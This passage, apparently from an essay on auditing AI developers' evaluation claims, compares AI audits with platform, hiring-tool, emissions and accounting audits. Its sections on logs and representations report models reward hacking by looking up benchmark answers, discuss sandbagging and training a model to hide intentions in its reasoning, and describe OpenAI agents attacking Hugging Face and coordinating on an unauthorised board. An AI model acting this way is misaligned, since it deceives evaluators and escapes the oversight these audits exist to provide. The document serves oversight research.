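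Power's argument fits the audits of systemic risk almost exactly. Albert reviewed all 19 of the first reports and found that auditors largely checked procedure. They confirmed that a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a countermeasure, and kept policies that matched the formal requirements. The DSA requires a fresh risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. They would have had to decide what counts as critical to say that a particular launch had needed an assessment.

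EY's report on YouTube went further and gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for other platforms. The regulation somewhat encourages this approach, because it requires auditors to test a platform's internal controls for every duty but to test its algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

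FTI Consulting's first-year audit of X showed that auditors had some choice. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms of service and explained its benchmark. It was also the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, although many of the failings it identified were procedural too, such as X's inability to produce a risk assessment that it said existed.

Auditors do find failures in outcomes when a duty is concrete. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports from the second year, including some from KPMG's own audits. The duty that most often drew negative conclusions, in 43% of reports, was to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. Auditors can check this by sampling notices. The duties on recommender systems drew no negative conclusions, and systemic risk had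 one of the highest shares of "positive with comments" conclusions. This does not show that platforms comply better with the duties on recommender systems than with the duty to send notices.

### Where DSA auditors declined to conclude

Auditors also withheld conclusions on some of the most important duties. An industry coalition including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised that auditors should often withhold conclusions on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. EY accordingly gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, reasoning that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in the DSA, and Albert suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

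In the first audits, EY declined to conclude on researcher access and on several of the reporting and complaints provisions for Facebook, and KPMG declined to conclude on researcher access for TikTok. In October 2025 the Commission made preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission also faulted Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions. Declining to conclude was better than giving a positive conclusion without enough evidence, but it meant the public learned nothing from the audits about the areas where the regulator had the strongest suspicions.

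X did not implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It replaced FTI with BDO for the second year's audit, and BDO followed the coalition's advice and reached no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services audited in both years, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Readers can learn little from the overall opinions. In the second year, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative opinion although only 6% of the individual conclusions were negative, because one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG also found that X received a negative opinion because of the number of investigations under way, even though none of its individual conclusions was negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

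The share of negative conclusions had been 11% in the first year. KPMG describes the fall as steady improvement, and platforms may well have complied better. But the second year also included four new platforms, X had a new auditor, and platforms still set many of the criteria themselves. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that these documents do not address whether companies keep their users safe. Companies were still publishing the third round in December 2026. In that round, FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across the site.

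### New York's prescribed ratio

New York City took nearly the opposite approach. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have had an independent auditor examine the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules prescribe the calculation. The auditor computes an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

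Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so the measure is reliable in the IAASB's sense. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, even though US federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Because the auditor does not have to give an opinion either, the work resembles agreed-upon procedures more than an audit, and readers have to decide for themselves what 0.75 means.

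Power's argument does not describe this case, because the auditor uses a measure of outcomes and can ignore the employer's management systems entirely. The problem was determining which employers had to be audited. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

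The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Two reviewers could therefore disagree widely about whether employers were obeying the law, even with an exact formula.

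A law on AI evaluations could make the same mistake. It might fix the 200 cyber tasks and ten attempts at each, then require the test only for models with "significant cyber capability". If Larkfield decided whether Lark belonged in that class, it could avoid the test by deciding that Lark did not. A prescribed measure can also divert attention from better questions. New York's ratio, for example, doesn't measure whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance and related work. Some wanted standards because they would bring consistency, while others felt that in practice standards often limit what an assurance provider looks at.

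### Greenhouse gases and sustainability reports

Greenhouse gas reporting is a more encouraging precedent. Rather than measuring all their emissions directly, companies usually multiply an activity, such as litres of fuel burned, by a factor for the gas it releases. The IAASB's standard for assurance on these figures, ISAE 3410 (2012), distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Scientific uncertainty comes from incomplete scientific knowledge of greenhouse gases. Estimation uncertainty comes from the company's own measurements and calculations, for instance when a meter is faulty or a supplier provides rough data.

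Under the standard, the criteria fix an assumption where the science is uncertain. To add methane to carbon dioxide, a company needs a figure for how much more a tonne of methane warms the planet over a century than a tonne of carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel put it at 25 in 2007 and at 28 in 2013. A company that released 1,000 tonnes of methane would report the equivalent of 25,000 or 28,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on which value its criteria specify. The auditor can check that the company used the specified value without settling the science, but must still examine the estimation uncertainty that remains. The standard's model reports also include a warning that the quantities are inherently uncertain.

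AI developers could adopt conventions too. If they all allowed ten attempts at each task, their scores would be easier to compare, even though nobody knows how many attempts a real attacker would make. The parallel with methane is weaker for Larkfield's threshold, because the methane convention rests on decades of physical measurement and no comparable research connects a score of 50% on Larkfield's tasks to an amount of harm.

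ISSA 5000 (2024), the IAASB's new standard for sustainability reports, extends this work to subjects such as working conditions and to statements about the future. When a report includes estimates, limited assurance mainly requires the auditor to consider whether the company chose a method that fits the criteria and applied it consistently. Reasonable assurance requires more, such as testing how the company made the estimate or producing an independent range.

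Limited assurance came first partly because it costs less and many companies had weak records. In the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (2022), EU lawmakers also reasoned that without an agreed assurance standard, people would have different expectations of reasonable assurance, especially for forward-looking and qualitative information. The directive therefore began with limited assurance and planned a possible move to reasonable assurance later. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping that step.

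Starting with limited assurance was more cautious than the EU's approach to platforms. It makes sense when the criteria are usable but companies' records and auditors' methods are still immature. It would not have solved the main problem with the DSA audits, which was the criteria.

Some evidence suggests that assurance finds mistakes in sustainability reports. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018) found that companies with assured reports were more likely to restate earlier figures. Companies with messier data may also be more likely to buy assurance, so the study doesn't show how much the auditors contributed. Still, a restatement corrects the reported figures themselves. Auditors of emissions examine management systems, as Power would expect, but they can also recalculate the reported tonnes.

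### Can audits produce the missing standards?

Power's critics can reply that he treats the lack of measures as more permanent than it is. Standards may develop from the disputes, comparisons and embarrassing failures that arise when auditors work without settled criteria, and company accounts are the best example of this.

A British law of 1844 required many companies to appoint auditors and present a "full and fair" balance sheet, but gave no rules for valuing the items on it. Parliament dropped the compulsory audit in 1856 and restored it in 1900. Meanwhile, courts decided some of what auditors had to do. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a manager had overstated the company's stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates for it. The Court of Appeal held that they had not failed in their duty. American auditors began to attend stock counts routinely only after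 1938, when investigators discovered that much of the stock of the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist.

Standards for the figures took longer still. In 1967 the British company AEI forecast a profit of £10 million while resisting a takeover by its rival GEC. After the takeover, AEI reported a loss of £4.5 million for the same year. The accountants attributed about £5 million of the difference to matters of fact and the other £9.5 million to judgement. The resulting criticism helped bring about a British committee on accounting standards in 1970. That was 126 years after the law first required a full and fair balance sheet.

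Practice helped produce standards, but slowly and largely through scandals that cost investors money, and someone with authority had to turn the lessons into rules. Much of this history fits Power's argument that auditors help make things auditable, but he worried that they would choose whatever was easiest to check.

Under the DSA, one standard developed much faster. In 2024, EY accepted a user's stated age as enough to meet the "reasonable certainty" test in the rule on adverts. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the broader duty to protect minors, under which self-declared age is no longer enough by itself. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) suggested that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks and that auditors could challenge platforms on the results. It left open how far this would happen, because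 the guidelines are not binding. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies were comparing their child protection processes with the guidelines by the time of the 2026 reports.

The audits weren't the only cause, since the Commission wrote the guidelines and was running its own investigations. But they made platforms' private definitions public, so regulators and critics could compare them. AI audits could do the same. If ten developers published their rules for cyber tests, a standard-setter could see that some allowed one attempt and others ten, and could ask each to justify its choice. Auditors would help most by saying which rules they found too weak, as FTI did with Pornhub's case against age checks, instead of only repeating management's definitions.

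## What can an auditor check in a reported result?

Auditors of online platforms reached their firmest conclusions where they could sample something concrete, such as a notice to a user. A test run is also concrete, so an auditor with access to the files can check most of what Larkfield claims without judging what the tasks measure. Larkfield claims that it ran 200 tasks on Lark and that Lark solved 62.

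How much checking the auditor does depends on materiality. For the decision on whether Lark needs extra safeguards, the auditor can tolerate a few marking errors, provided that the record could not be hiding the 38 further successes that would take the score to 50%. Chance is very unlikely to account for a gap of that size, since the 95% sampling interval runs only from about 25% to 37%. (An insurer choosing between Lark and a rival that scored 33% would need a much more exact count.)

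### The version and the logs

The auditor first confirms that the model Larkfield tested is the one it is releasing. Model names are unreliable for this, because one source may write "gpt-4" where another writes "gpt-4-0613". Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had to build software to match up names when they gathered more than 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards*. Comparing hashes is a better method. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the testing software recorded the hash of Lark's file at the start of each run, the auditor can calculate the released file's hash and check that they match.

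The hashes of the tested and released models may differ for innocent reasons. A developer might compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which would change the file's hash. A match also covers only the model, but customers use it with standing instructions, tools and safety filters. The auditor would have to compare those settings separately or run some of the tasks on the product itself.

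The auditor next checks the logs. In a test like Larkfield's, the log of an attempt (often called a transcript) records each command the model issued and each result that came back. There should be 200 logs, each showing one attempt with the tools and computing budget that Larkfield disclosed. The auditor also looks for equipment faults. If the target computer never started in 15 of the tasks, Lark could not have solved them, and Larkfield did not run 200 tasks as it claimed.

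Logs can also show that a model passed a test without using the skill being tested. In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, described a search of its own logs for cheating. One of its tests used 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, and in four successful attempts the model had found a published solution online. In another test, several models caused the effect that the grader checked for without exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one solution in a file that the models could open.

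Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of these benchmarks, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss such infrequent behaviour. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that there were too many logs for people to read, so AI reviewers searched them. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the search could have missed others.

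Cheating can be common. The coding-tool company Cursor audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successful runs by one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. At that rate, 39 of Lark's 62 successes would have come from looking up the answer. Removing them would lower the score, so Larkfield's claim to be under the threshold would still hold, but the reported 31% would be far too high under any rule that counts cheating as failure.

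### Regrading a sample

A single log can be very long, so the auditor will probably regrade only a sample. The new grades should come from someone who has not seen the old ones. If the original grader was an AI model, the auditor can compare its grades with those of human experts. The UK government's testing institute (AISI) calibrates its own automated graders this way, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

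Suppose that 10 of the 200 logs are marked wrongly and the auditor draws 30 at random. The chance that the first mismarked log is left out of the sample is 170/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also left out is 169/199, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 19%, so the auditor would miss all ten errors nearly one time in five. Those errors could change the score by at most five percentage points. If all ten were successes that the grader had wrongly failed, the correct score would be 72 out of 200, or 36%, instead of the reported 31%.

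The auditor can also choose a better sample. For the threshold claim, all 30 logs should come from the 138 attempts marked unsolved, because only those could include missed successes. If 38 of those marks were wrong, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about 1 in 67,000. If the sample contained no errors, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most 11 of the 138 marks were wrong, which would put the score no higher than 36.5%. With up to four errors in the sample, the auditor could still rule out 38 wrong marks at the same level of confidence, but with five the auditor would have to mark more logs to do so.

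The same sample would be much weaker evidence if Lark had solved 94 tasks instead of 62. Six successes wrongly marked as failures would then be enough to bring the true score to the threshold, and a sample of 30 logs from the 106 failures would miss all six about 13% of the time. An auditor should therefore choose the sample size based on how close the score is to the threshold. A standard sample of 30 would be too small when the score is close, which is when readers most need the audit.

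### Rerunning the tasks and recounting the score

The auditor has to rerun some of the tasks to check that the logs match what Lark really does, because regrading can't show this. Suppose the auditor picks 50 at random. In the invented figures used earlier, there are 84 tasks out of 200 that Lark solves half the time. About 21 of these would be in the sample, and around ten of them would probably come out differently on the second run. A task-by-task comparison would look alarming even though nothing was wrong. The total number of successes is more stable, and the totals from the two runs would be within six of each other about 95% of the time.

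Six successes out of 50 is 12 percentage points. With a rerun of this size, the auditor could detect an invented score, or a harness very different from the one Larkfield described, but could not reliably detect a small exaggeration. The auditor could narrow the range by running each task several times, though this would cost more.

A rerun also requires the same model and the same settings. Developers often replace models, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators keep access to the tested version after an update supersedes it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the limit on the length of the model's output. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.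 When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of these differences presumably come from settings rather than mistakes, but a reader can't tell which without knowing the settings.

Recounting is the easiest procedure, because the auditor only has to add up the marks and divide by the number of tasks. Errors tend to be in the number of tasks. If the target computer crashed in 12 tasks and Larkfield dropped them, the score would be 62 out of 188, or 33%. If Larkfield counted them as failures, the score would stay at 31%. Either rule could be acceptable, but Larkfield must have stated it in the basis of preparation and followed it.

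### Looking for missing runs

Even if the 200 logs are all in order, Larkfield may have selected them from a larger set of runs. To find out, the auditor has to start from a record that the evaluation team does not control, such as the scheduling or billing records of the computers that run the tests, and check whether each testing job matches a run that Larkfield reported. Accountants similarly look for unrecorded debts by tracing delivery notes to a company's list of what it owes.

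Some unreported runs matter much more than others. Suppose Larkfield ran the identical test five times and published only the lowest score. With Lark's invented figures, the lowest of five runs would on average be only about five successes below a typical one. Publishing it would be dishonest, but it could not hide that a model was well over the threshold. Leaving out a run with different settings could be far more misleading, because Lark would have scored 52% with ten attempts at each task. The auditor should look first for unreported runs that gave Lark more attempts, better tools or extra training. If Larkfield ran tests on computers the auditor does not know about, the search will not find them, and the auditor will have to rely on management's written representation that there were none.

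### Errors in the test itself

Any of these procedures can miss a flaw in the tasks. If a grader rejects a correct answer, a rerun will produce the same wrong mark, and a recount will include it.

Suppose that 24 of Larkfield's 200 tasks have graders that reject correct answers, and that Lark was marked as failing all 24. If Larkfield removes those tasks, the score is 62 out of 176, or 35%. If Lark solved all of them, the score is 86 out of 200, or 43%. Both scores are under the threshold, but the sampling interval around 43% reaches 49.9%, so faulty graders in 12% of the tasks could remove nearly all of Larkfield's margin. The auditor would have good reason to require Larkfield to repair the graders and test again before the auditor gives an opinion.

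Widely used benchmarks have had more errors than this. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

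Lark coincidentally also failed 138 tasks. If 59.4% of those were flawed too, 82 of its failures would be in doubt, more than twice the 38 needed to reach the threshold. This would not mean that Lark had solved them, but an auditor could no longer say that marking errors were immaterial. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, where flaws are probably more common. An auditor would examine Lark's failures for the same reason.

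The audit also found errors that can make a model look more skilled than it is. Leading models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, which means they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The auditor cannot assume that the effect of leaked answers cancels out the effect of flawed tests, which can understate a model's skill.

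OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, then audited the benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the agents to say that a task's main problem was tests that let incomplete work pass. The error rate an auditor reports could therefore differ noticeably depending on which group reviewed the tasks. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

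The history of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is more worrying for anyone who relies on samples. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 147 out of 350, or 42% (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

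The benchmark changed between the two reviews, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But bad luck in sampling is a poor explanation for so large a difference, and it seems more likely that the earlier reviewers missed faults in the problems they checked. The calculations for Lark's regrading assume that the person marking the sample can recognize a wrong mark. If that person misses most errors, a clean sample of 30 proves very little, and a clean sample of 100 isn't much better. For hard tasks, an auditor should probably have people and AI reviewers review them separately, and include some tasks with known faults to see how many they find.

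### What access does an auditor need?

Most of these procedures require records and not the model. The table sets out the access that Larkfield would have to give.

| Procedure | What the auditor needs from Larkfield | Access to Lark itself |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version | Hashes recorded during the test, and the settings of the product | Supervised access to the released file |
| Inspect the logs | Complete logs, including commands and their results | None |
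| Regrade a sample | Logs, tasks and marking rules | None |
| Rerun a sample | The harness, the tasks and the exact settings | Ability to give it tasks and see the outputs |
| Recount the score | The mark for every task | None |
| Look for missing runs | Scheduling and billing records | None |
| Check the tasks | Tasks, graders and reference solutions | None |

Someone who can only send Lark questions and read its answers can run a new test but cannot check Larkfield's. Proposals on access usually start from the needs of evaluators, who want to know what a model can do. So do the levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, which cover access to the model, information about it, and time.

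Their lowest level, AL1, gives the evaluator minimal information and "black-box" access, which means seeing only what the model produces. They suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little risk. AL2, for significant jumps in capability, provides substantial information and "grey-box" access, which includes some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. AL3 provides comprehensive information and "white-box" access, which lets the evaluator examine all the internal calculations and train the model further. The researchers match the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

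An auditor of Larkfield's record and result claims would want an unusual combination, with black-box access to Lark but very full information about the test. AL1 offers too little information, while the extra model access in AL3 mainly helps with the later question of whether 31% reflects Lark's true capability. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could leave the auditor able to rerun tasks but unable to see a single original log. It would be safer to list the records by name. (The access levels also say nothing about how much confidence a reader should have in the conclusion, which is what the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are for.)

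Evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had earlier estimated that even its lightest, fully automated testing took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. An auditor can still check records after the release, because the logs will still exist. But if the audit finishes a month later, customers will have relied on an unaudited statement for that month.

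Developers have reasonable concerns about showing outsiders their logs, which may contain trade secrets or working attack methods. Other industries deal with this through confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises. OpenAI allowed something similar after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at the company for a total of six days to study what the agents had done. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. An audit report on Larkfield could include a similar statement.

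### Audit cards and what a report must disclose

An auditor can see records that the public cannot, but readers still need enough detail to judge the work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of disclosures to accompany an evaluation, either as a separate document or as part of the developer's report. A card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, it should justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations.

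The researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no disclosure) to 2 (comprehensive disclosure) on each point. The average was 1.25 for what the report evaluated and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. These scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could earn full marks on outside review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why. Later reports may disclose more, but the pattern is a problem for auditors. A reader who knows the evaluators' method but not their access cannot tell whether they wrote "we found no errors" after searching every log or after reading a summary.

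Larkfield's card would have to include its basis of preparation and the hash of the tested version to make the result checkable. It should also give the number of runs Larkfield started and the number it reported. The card should include how many logs the auditor regraded, how the auditor chose them and how many marks it changed. For example, "The auditor regraded 30 of the 138 unsolved attempts and changed one mark" is much more informative than "the auditor performed sample testing".

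Not all of this has to be public. The international network of government evaluation bodies, now called the AAIMES Network, favors openness by default, except for dangerous material and test questions that could leak into training data. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Similarly, for FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its code and a viewer for the logs on 12 public problems, but most of the scores it reports come from private problems. Outsiders can inspect the method closely but cannot recount the main result. Larkfield could likewise publish logs for a few retired tasks and leave the recount to its auditor.

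A card should also specify when the result expires. Staufer and colleagues list possible triggers: substantial further training, changes to the system's components, and use in a new setting. If Larkfield retrains Lark a month after release, the hash will change, and the audited 31% will apply only to the old version, which customers can no longer buy.

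## How much can rest on the developer's own statements?

An auditor who has searched Larkfield's billing records for missing runs still has to ask whether Larkfield tested Lark anywhere else. If a senior manager answers in writing, the answer is a written representation. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish edition of the international standard for audits of company accounts, defines this as a written statement that management gives the auditor to confirm certain matters or support other evidence. ISAE 3000's similar rules for other subjects would cover Larkfield's statement.

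### Necessary but never sufficient

The IAASB tells auditors to request two representations in every engagement under ISAE 3000. Larkfield would have to state that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of. It would also have to confirm that it measured Lark against the criteria and left nothing relevant out of the result. The auditor can request others, such as a statement that Larkfield considers any uncorrected errors immaterial.

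Auditors need these statements because they can search only the files they reach, and only management can say that there are no others. The guidance on company accounts in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* similarly states that other evidence alone cannot show whether management has met its responsibilities. Asking for an answer in writing also gives managers a reason to check it first.

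A representation is never enough by itself, because the auditor would then be vouching for Larkfield's claim on Larkfield's word. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, calls representations necessary but not sufficient evidence. Under ISAE 3000, even a reliable representation does not reduce the auditor's other work, and it cannot replace evidence the auditor could reasonably expect to find. Larkfield could not offer a letter about the number of attempts in place of the logs. The auditors in the Kingston Cotton Mill case made roughly this mistake when they accepted a manager's certificates for stock. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* on the revised ISA 580, the board began revising the standard in 2004 partly because of concern that auditors were still relying too heavily on representations.

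If Larkfield refuses to give a representation, the refusal is itself evidence. After a refusal, or if a representation proves unreliable, the auditor must discuss the matter with Larkfield, reconsider how far to trust its other answers, and decide what this means for the conclusion. Suppose Larkfield states that it ran no other tests, and the auditor then finds an invoice for a run with ten attempts at each task. The auditor would need the results of that run and would have to ask what else Larkfield had got wrong. The rule for company accounts is stricter. The auditor must decline to give any opinion if management's statements about its own responsibilities are missing or unreliable.

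### Five facts that Larkfield knows best

*Dropped runs.* Searching the billing and scheduling records would probably take days rather than weeks. After that, the auditor needs Larkfield's statement only for tests run elsewhere, such as on a contractor's computers.

With access to the training data, the auditor could check whether Lark was trained on the test by searching for the text of the 200 tasks. This is fairly cheap but would miss paraphrases. The auditor could instead commission new tasks and see whether Lark does worse on them. Even if 50 new tasks were exactly as hard as the old ones, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 percentage points either way, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect. With 200 new tasks, that gap would shrink to about 9 points, but the auditor would have to pay for a second full test. This may not be worth the money for the threshold claim,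 because leaked answers usually raise a score, so Lark's true ability would be even further below 50%. A customer buying Lark to test its own defences would care much more about an inflated score.

*Training against the evaluation.* Larkfield might also have lowered Lark's score by training it to give up on anything that resembles the test tasks, and an attacker might be able to undo this with further training. To check, the auditor could train a copy of Lark on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. That takes specialists, computing power and the deepest level of access to the model. A jump would also be hard to interpret, because Lark might have learned a new skill rather than recovered a suppressed one. The auditor could instead have an AI model search the training data for relevant examples. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants this kind of access for investigating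 AI incidents. Developers may well resist, because the contents of their training data are valuable to competitors.

An auditor can use logs to check which elicitation methods Larkfield tried, but not whether a better one exists. A second team could spend weeks on its own prompts and tools. A much higher score would disprove a claim that Larkfield had drawn out Lark's best performance, but a similar score wouldn't prove it. Larkfield could more safely state that it knows of no method that raises the score by more than five points. Because that claim is about what Larkfield knows, an auditor could find evidence against it in Larkfield's own records or by interviewing its staff.

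Larkfield may have a stronger version of Lark, either one with more training or one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. To check, the auditor could compare a list of stored models with records of large training jobs. This would take little computing, but Larkfield would have to show the auditor its whole research programme, including models it has told nobody about. Without that access, the auditor has little to rely on besides Larkfield's own statements.

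If the developer's representation is the only evidence for a material fact, the evidence is insufficient, and the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion that depends on that fact. The 31% score does not depend on whether a stronger version of Lark exists, but a claim about the most that Lark can do would have to be conditional on there being no stronger version.

### OpenAI's answers about GPT-5

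METR faced this problem in 2025, when it spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5. It wanted to know whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and copy itself outside human control. It tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely. Part of its evidence was OpenAI's answers to what METR called an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the main assumptions and summarises examples of the answers. The last column of the table gives METR's own evidence alongside them.

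| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training had encouraged GPT-5 to hide information or otherwise made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning | A review of the model's written reasoning in 789 runs |
| GPT-5 was not much better than existing models at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | Its capabilities fitted the increase in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | A time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the long-term trend |
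| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance | Results obtained with METR's own methods |

METR's evidence was consistent with these answers but could not confirm them. An AI monitor found no clear sign of deliberate underperformance in the 789 runs. That finding would lose most of its value if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning, and METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not.

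METR acknowledged that it had not used rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined the tests. After reviewing what OpenAI had told it, METR thought this would have required an unlikely leap in ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

Later that year, METR published a similar list with its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they were true. This seems the right approach, because readers can see which parts of the conclusion would fail if OpenAI were wrong. The list was also longer, with OpenAI now stating that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight.

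One answer had improved. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance, but for the later model it said it had shared any such technique with METR, which could then try it. Another answer still referred to GPT-5's reasoning, not the new model's. That may only be an error in METR's summary, but Larkfield's auditor could not accept a representation about Lark's predecessor. ISAE 3000 also requires auditors to get representations dated as close as practicable to the report's date, so old answers need updating. OpenAI updated its answers when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

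The exact wording of the GPT-5 answers is not public. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some other details, and that this did not affect its conclusions. But the wording of a representation matters. "No direct training pressure" to hide reasoning does not rule out indirect pressure. A technique that raised Lark's score from 31% to 45% might not count as a drastic improvement, yet it would use up most of Larkfield's margin.

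### What investigators took on trust after the Hugging Face attack

Wijk and colleagues had much more evidence when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to coordinate.

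At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could miss behaviour that OpenAI had not thought to look for. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

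Larkfield's auditor could test a statement that "these are all the logs" in the same way, by checking the logs against a second record. In the OpenAI case, both records came from OpenAI, so the test could have missed anything absent from both.

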